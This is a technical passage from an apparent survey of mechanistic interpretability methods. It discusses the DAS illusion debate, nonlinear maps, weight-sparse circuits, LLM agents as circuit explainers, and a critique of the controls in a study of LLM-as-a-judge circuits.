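Most of the effect of the direction in the MLP depends on a part of it that has no effect by itself, and replacing all the MLP's activations slightly favors the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction evidently doesn't show that the MLP has learned anything about names.

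Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally vary in directions that later parts of the model ignore, and that a patch using this variation reveals a fact about the network's geometry. They also argue that the MLP result was never a successful explanation, since only 4.2% of the answers flipped. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second objection. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half (46.7%) is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher who looked only at the logit difference could still be misled.

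Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the check can reject a correct explanation. They apply the check to the third unit of the copying network. Removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the remaining vector is much shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output reaches 5. Rescaling therefore weakens Wu and colleagues' objection, although they say it would strengthen it. But the misleading direction leaves the same vector after rescaling, so the check cannot distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one in this network. On GPT-2 small, it did distinguish the MLP from the residual stream.

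*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits the dispute by comparing the effect of patching each direction with the effect of patching the full activation at the same location. It notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues consider valid has a larger effect than the full patch, so a larger effect alone doesn't prove an illusion. The MLP result is more suspicious because the full patch there has the opposite effect.

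None of this affects the edges in a circuit found by edge attribution, because patching an edge replaces the sending node's entire output. The problem arises when a researcher then claims that a particular direction in that output carries a particular variable.

### When the map does the work

DAS uses a linear map between the model's activations and the algorithm's variables. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and models may store some information in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm for the task under five assumptions:

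- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the activations still identify the whole prompt, and some setting of them produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. A flexible enough map can connect the two, so the swap succeeds even if the network never computes the algorithm's variable.

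Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for IOI on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names, and the map is a small reversible neural network. With eight layers, it reached nearly 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, even before training began. The model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. Maps for the smallest models also worked, although those models never learned IOI. In these cases, the map must be doing the task, and the model only turns the map's output into names.

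Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. High accuracy is therefore better evidence when the map is linear, but a linear map will miss anything the model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

The theorem does not guarantee that a researcher can learn the perfect map from limited data, or that the map will work on new prompts. On a task of comparing pairs of vectors, even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50% accuracy for one of three algorithms, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. But the IOI accuracies come from held-out prompts, so testing on new prompts is not enough to rule out a map that performs the computation itself. Comparing against random models, as with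 probes, is a better control, and these maps fail that comparison.

This problem differs from non-uniqueness, where several algorithms can fit a network even without a flexible map. An account tested only by swapping the complete outputs of heads and MLPs avoids the dilemma because the test uses no learned map.

### Circuits small enough to explain by hand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models that should be easier to explain, rather than looking for better ways to explain ordinary ones. Most weights in these OpenAI models are zero, and in the sparsest models only about one in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few places, and training has less room to spread a computation over many neurons.

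Gao and colleagues trained the models to write Python and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. A node in these circuits is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight, so their sizes can't be compared with counts of edges between heads and MLPs. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Masks also found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient attribution did.

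Gao and colleagues then explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines the closing mark.

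**Closing a nested list** takes 7 nodes and 4 edges. The model has to choose between one closing bracket and two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, which gives a rough measure of depth. A later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. (To get the circuit this small, Gao and colleagues removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate.)

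The circuit that tracks a variable's type uses seven attention channels in two heads. If the code contains "current = set()", the first head copies the name "current" to the position of "set()". When "current" appears again, the second head uses the name to find that position and retrieve the type.

The account of the nested-list circuit predicts specific mistakes. If the model averages over all tokens, a long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list with too few brackets. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should make it use too many. Both kinds of prompt caused the predicted mistakes, and the long lists also caused them in ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the account, since the mistakes occur with nothing ablated and on prompts unlike those used to find the circuit.

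Gao and colleagues used mean ablation for the circuits themselves, with averages taken over the training text. They checked separately that removing the circuit ruined performance. Patching from a matched prompt gave good scores much more easily, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. In one version of the variable task, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching preserves what the prompts share, so the name stays in place everywhere and the circuit can omit the step that copies it, which is half of the explanation.

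Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing. Swapping values that an account treats as equivalent preserved performance on only some tasks. Replacing the irrelevant nodes with values from random text was also a much harder test than mean ablation. They argue that this matters little, because unusual activations should usually lower a circuit's score. But the Edge Pruning circuit for IOI favoured the right name much more strongly under mean ablation than under patching, so freezing nodes can also make a circuit look better than it is.

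These methods are also far from practical for large models, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues began linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changing a feature in the sparse model produces a matching change in the ordinary model.

### Language models as circuit explainers

A day of work per circuit is too slow if automated searches produce hundreds of circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language model agents can do the work instead. Their benchmark uses 84 InterpBench models whose circuits contain 163 components in total. The agent receives the circuit and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and has to explain each component and the overall task. The circuits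 come from known programs, so the explanations can be checked against a correct answer. They left out IOI because the agents might have remembered it from published papers.

The HyVE system analyzes one component at a time. An agent examines the component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, plans an intervention to test it, and writes and runs the code. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. At the end, it assigns each component one of five general roles, such as combining two values or averaging over positions.

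| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so always choosing that role would be right 44% of the time. The task descriptions are better evidence of understanding.

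The agents went wrong more often in testing their hypotheses than in forming them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters judged nearly all the hypotheses from the three proprietary models to be fully supported by the agent's own observations. But some plans tested only part of the hypothesis. For instance, one agent proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but its test did not check the role of earlier tokens. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often could not get them to run, mostly because of ordinary programming errors. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors, but that would not fix experiments that test the wrong thing.

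An agent can also reach the right answer without any causal evidence. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described the task correctly 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the model in 4. Grading only the final descriptions would not have revealed this lack of causal evidence, and a circuit in an ordinary language model has no known program to grade a description against.

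Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Some of its components seem to carry the answer but have little effect when removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best task descriptions on the benchmark, explained only one. It often treated a component's correlation with the answer as evidence that the component helped produce it.

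## How do the checks work out on one published set of small circuits?

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports circuits as small as five edges and includes more controls than most such studies, so it is a useful example of the checks used together. It studies how language models grade text. Developers often use one model to score another's answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, but the verdict can depend on the format they ask for. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

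The researchers' explanation is that a shared set of components, which they call the Latent Evaluator, forms the judgement, and that other components then turn it into a number or a word. They studied five models: Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each model graded five kinds of text:

- sentences, for grammar (the CoLA dataset)
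- pairs of statements, for whether the second follows from the first (MNLI)
- pairs of sentences, for similarity (STS-B)
- chatbot responses, for helpfulness (RewardBench)
- reviews, for how positive they are (Yelp)

### Tracing a rating

The clean and corrupted prompts contain different texts with opposite labels, such as a five-star and a one-star review. They have the same number of tokens and the same ending, which asks for a rating from 1 to 5. There were 145 pairs for CoLA and up to 500 for MNLI. The metric is the expected rating:

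EV = Σ r · P(r)

If the model gives 60% to "4" and 40% to "5", the expected rating is 4.4. The probabilities cover only the rating tokens, so a component that makes the model more likely to output a number, without favoring any particular rating, has no effect on the metric.

The researchers scored edges with position-aware EAP, which gives an edge a separate score at each token position:

score = m · (clean output − corrupted output) · gradient

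Here m is 1 if the clean prompt gets the higher rating and −1 if it gets the lower one. Each case covers half of the pairs, so without m the scores would tend to cancel.

They used one gradient per pair, taken on the corrupted prompt, instead of averaging several as EAP-IG does. Taking the gradient on the corrupted prompt makes this a denoising search, so it is likely to miss edges that matter only in combination.

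Positions are counted backwards from the end of the prompt, so the words of the question and the final "Rating:" line up across pairs, but the words of the graded text don't. An edge that reads the decisive word of a review may have its score spread over many positions, which could favour edges near the end of the prompt.

### Twenty-one successes and four failures

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating between the two prompts. (The researchers give no exact cutoff for "nearly all".) The full graph is enormous by comparison, with about 1.46 million candidate edges for CoLA on Gemma-3-12B. These are some of the successes and all four failures:

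| Model and task | Edges | Median share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, RewardBench | 5 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 25 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 50 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 100 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-12B, RewardBench | up to 200 | Near 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Yelp | up to 200 | Near 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MNLI | up to 200 | Climbs more slowly |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Yelp | up to 200 | Peaks at about 0.40, then falls |

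The researchers attribute the two Gemma failures to entanglement, meaning that this model's judging components also handle world knowledge. Their main evidence is that zeroing Gemma-3-12B's Latent Evaluator cut its accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while zeroing the same number and kind of random components cut it only to 56%. But they built that Latent Evaluator from the circuits for CoLA, MNLI and STS-B, the three tasks on which Gemma-3-12B's small circuits work. Entanglement in those circuits doesn't explain why the search failed on the other two tasks.

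### What the five edges do

The faithfulness test restores clean values along the selected edges in a corrupted run. These values can include results computed outside the circuit, as with the 157 edges into the output of GPT-2 small. A circuit with an edge that carries the finished rating can therefore pass the test even if it leaves out all the steps that computed the rating.

This probably accounts for the five-edge circuit. The researchers say that its edges lie deep in the model and that the rating recovers as soon as they are restored. The result is good evidence of where the rating reaches the output, but it doesn't show that five edges can judge whether a response is helpful. To show that, the researchers would have to patch every other edge in a clean run instead. The same objection applies to the other 20 successes, though a circuit of 200 edges may well include some of the earlier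 steps.

### The controls

Random sets of 200 edges score near zero, which is strong evidence that the choice of edges matters, but nearly all serious candidate circuits would pass this test. A harder baseline would draw random edges from the last few layers at the "Rating:" position, where a restored value is most likely to contain the answer.

The researchers repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B with a second scoring method, which used the backward pass from relevance patching (RelP). The top 200 edges from the two methods had an average overlap score of 0.43 on Qwen and 0.41 on Gemma, so the methods shared nearly 60% of these edges. To measure the overlap expected by chance, the researchers drew 500 random subsets from each method's candidate edges. In 99% of draws, the overlap score was at most about 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Gemma.

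The agreement between the two methods is therefore not due to chance, and the result can't depend entirely on the ordinary gradient. The methods could still share a bias, since they use the same prompts, metric and candidate edges. If both simply favoured late edges at the end of the prompt, their overlap would also exceed that of edges drawn uniformly at random. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful. On Yelp with Gemma-3-12B, the two methods had an overlap of 0.50, above that model's average, although the circuit recovered almost none of the rating.

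**ACDC.** ACDC uses no gradients, so it is a more independent check, but the researchers ran it only on MNLI, with ten pairs of prompts. The top 200 edges had these overlaps:

| Methods compared | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Position-aware EAP and its RelP version | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Position-aware EAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| RelP version and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.05 |

An overlap of 0.03 between two sets of 200 edges means about 12 shared edges. That is still several times what chance would produce, and the researchers write that the comparison "points the same way", but ACDC seems to have found a different circuit. The components overlap more, at 0.16 on Qwen and 0.31 on Gemma. Ten pairs are too few to settle the matter, but this control does little to rule out that the circuit depends on the search method.

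**Split halves and new wording.** The researchers split the pairs into two random halves, searched each half separately and compared the results, ten times for each combination. They also repeated the search with reworded instructions. The first version changes only the instruction, for example to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5". The second also renames labels in the prompt, so that "Premise" and "Hypothesis" become "Statement A" and "Statement B". These are the overlaps for the top 100 edges, ignoring token positions:

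| Model and task | Two halves of the data | New instruction | New instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoLA | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STS-B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Splitting the data in half tests whether the edges are a product of one particular sample. A substantial part of each circuit recurs across the halves, whereas random subsets overlap by at most 0.07. But none of the 22 combinations tested reached an overlap of 0.8, the tentative minimum that Méloux and colleagues suggest for calling a circuit stable. Halving the data makes this a harsher test than their bootstrap. For RewardBench on Gemma-3-27B, the task with the five-edge circuit, the overlap was only 0.29.

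The researchers treat the split-half figure as a ceiling and conclude that new wording changes a circuit about as much as new data does. This is too generous, because repeating the search on the same texts with the same wording should give an overlap of 1. If the reworded prompts contain the same texts, the whole drop from 1 to between 0.54 and 0.74 comes from the wording. A sizeable minority of the circuits' edges depend on the phrasing, though most don't.

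Renaming the labels reduces the overlap more, as the last column shows. For STS-B on Qwen, the overlap among the top 50 edges fell to 0.18, lower than the usual overlap between circuits for different grading tasks. Some of the edges therefore seem to handle the prompt's layout rather than the text's quality. But the second version also rephrases the question, so the labels may not have caused all of the difference.

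**Changing the cutoff.** The Latent Evaluator at 50 edges is fully contained in the Latent Evaluator at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, which the researchers report as a further sign of stability. This would hold for any rankings. The top 50 edges of a ranking are always among its top 100, so the intersection of two such lists can only grow as the cutoff rises.

### What the study did not test

The study has no completeness test. In the nearest experiment, the researchers replace the Latent Evaluator's edges with corrupted values, starting with the highest-ranked. Ratings hold up at first and then collapse, and accuracy on MNLI often drops after a single edge is replaced. This shows that the model needs those edges, but not that the circuit contains everything else the model uses. The researchers also don't describe removing random edges on the rating tasks for comparison.

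They did not look for other circuits with little overlap either, though they had reason to. They suggest that the halves agree less on Gemma-3-27B because the model can route a judgement through several equivalent pathways, and each half of the data picks out different ones. They could test this by scoring each half's circuit on the other half's pairs. If both circuits did well, the low overlap would reflect real alternatives instead of noise. The ACDC circuit is another obvious candidate for an alternative circuit, but the researchers report no faithfulness score for it.

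None of the searches used a model with random weights, or even one with a few randomised layers. The researchers also don't mention using separate pairs to test faithfulness, so the scores apparently come from the same pairs used to rank the edges.

The headline scores are medians, so a perfect score does not show how well the worse half of the pairs recovered. If 51 of 101 pairs recovered fully and the other 50 not at all, the median would be 1.0, but the mean would be about 0.5. The researchers had a good reason to use medians, because pairs with nearly equal ratings can produce extreme ratios, and they put the means and confidence intervals in supplementary files. The limitation matters most on RewardBench, where the models' expected ratings correlate with the human labels at only 0.24 to 0.54, so many pairs probably differ little in rating.

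An appendix also reports a ratio of means, which gives more weight to pairs with large differences. For MNLI on Gemma-3-12B, this ratio peaks at 1.10 with five edges, whereas the median takes 25 edges to reach 0.96. The researchers call the 1.10 an artefact. Alternatively, pairs with large differences may need fewer edges, in which case the size of the circuit depends on the averaging method. The same tasks fail on this model under both scores.

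### Is there a shared evaluator?

Even a correct set of edges would not show whether the Latent Evaluator forms a judgement independent of the format. The researchers tested this by taking its activations from a prompt that received a high rating and inserting them into a prompt that would normally get the answer "No". If the Latent Evaluator carries the judgement, the answer should become "Yes". The researchers expected no effect if the later, format-specific components make the judgement.

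Results varied widely. On Qwen2.5-7B, the answer flipped in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and in 66% on Yelp. Of the 24 combinations tested, six had flip rates above 90% and 11 had rates below 10%. The researchers take the successes as evidence for the shared evaluator and mostly attribute the failures to output components that don't accept the inserted pattern. That may be right, but it means their account fits either result. They acknowledge that a failure could also mean the evaluator's activations are specific to one format.

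Steering gives better support for a signal shared between tasks. The researchers averaged the difference between high-rated and low-rated grammar examples, then added twice that average while the model graded MNLI. The expected rating on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.75 to 4.94. In a control on Gemma-3-12B, random changes of the same size lowered the rating in all 20 runs. But on Qwen2.5-7B, adding a direction taken from yes-or-no questions about similarity lowered the similarity rating from 2.86 to 2.08. The researchers see this as confirming the split between judging and formatting, although one would expect a format-independent judgement to transfer.

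The evaluator may also serve tasks other than judging. In three of the five models, the version used for the knowledge tests contains only MLPs, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found in circuits for many unrelated tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B, 200-edge circuits for answering factual questions that require some reasoning included 82% to 90% of the evaluator's components. The researchers suggest that such questions also involve evaluation, but general processing that most prompts need would explain the overlap equally well.

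### The animacy circuits

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* applies a different set of controls to EAP-IG circuits for choosing a living or non-living noun. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for someone like an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. The search tried budgets from 30 edges upwards and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The resulting circuits are far larger than the judge circuits:

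| Model | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness | Faithfulness of the model without the top 20 edges | Best new circuit without those 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The sizes are not directly comparable because the animacy graph merges all connections between two components into one edge, while edges in the judge circuits are selected at single positions.

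The animacy study tested its circuits on 3,800 to 4,234 pairs per model that were held out from the search. It also repeated the search on three samples of 500 pairs and found overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. Both controls are stronger than those for the judge circuits, although the held-out pairs share many nouns and verbs with the search pairs.

Removing the top 20 edges almost eliminated the behaviour in all four models. Removing the most damaging set of 20 from ranks 21 to 200 still left a faithfulness of 0.58. The top 20 edges therefore matter more to the behaviour than other highly ranked edges, which comparisons with random edges could not have shown.

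The researchers then deleted those 20 edges, searched for a backup circuit and found none. This adds little because the entire remaining model could hardly do the task, as the last two columns of the table show. A circuit made from its parts was unlikely to do much better. The 20 edges seem to be a bottleneck that two quite different circuits could share. To find such circuits, a search would have to discourage reuse of the first circuit's edges without forbidding it.

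The animacy study also tested whether its circuits worked on new material. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the possible answers, using names instead of common nouns, the circuits were right only 5% to 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. The researchers say their circuits are neither complete nor unique descriptions of what the models do. Like the judge study, this one did not test models with random weights.

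### The judge circuits against an audit checklist

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for a shared system of guidelines and continuous review. As an example, they describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism, which a third study showed were both partly right. One prototype is a ten-item checklist for claims about minimal circuits. A language model reads the written explanation and marks whether it provides clear evidence for each item. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit passed the first eight items and failed the last two.

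Applied to the judge circuits, with some weight given to the quality of the evidence, the checklist comes out like this:

| Item | Evidence for the judge circuits | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a minimal or sparse circuit | Claims sparse circuits, but not that every edge is needed | Yes, for sparse |
| Sufficiency | Up to 200 edges restore the rating in 21 of 25 combinations, using values computed by the whole model | Partly |
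| Necessity | Ratings collapse as edges are removed, with no random removals for comparison | Partly |
| Small circuit | 5 to 200 edges, from a graph with over a million | Yes |
| Robustness to held-out data or shifts | Overlap across split halves and new wording, but no faithfulness scores on new pairs | Partly |
| Not cherry-picked | Results for all 25 combinations, including the four failures | Yes |
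| Causal validation | Patching, steering and transfer between formats, with mixed results | Yes |
| Sanity checks and null baselines | Random edges, random subsets and random steering directions, but no random weights | Partly |
| Multiple initialisations or seeds | Ten random splits (the search itself has no random step) | Partly |
| Ties in greedy pruning | The method keeps the top edges without greedy pruning, and the study does not examine near-ties at the cutoff | Not applicable |

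The checklist has no item for completeness, for alternative circuits, or for which values the circuit's edges carry during the faithfulness test. A tool that only looks for evidence in the text could easily mark the five-edge circuit as sufficient. Lan and colleagues do recommend randomised weights and checks for redundant pathways in their longer list of guidelines, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.
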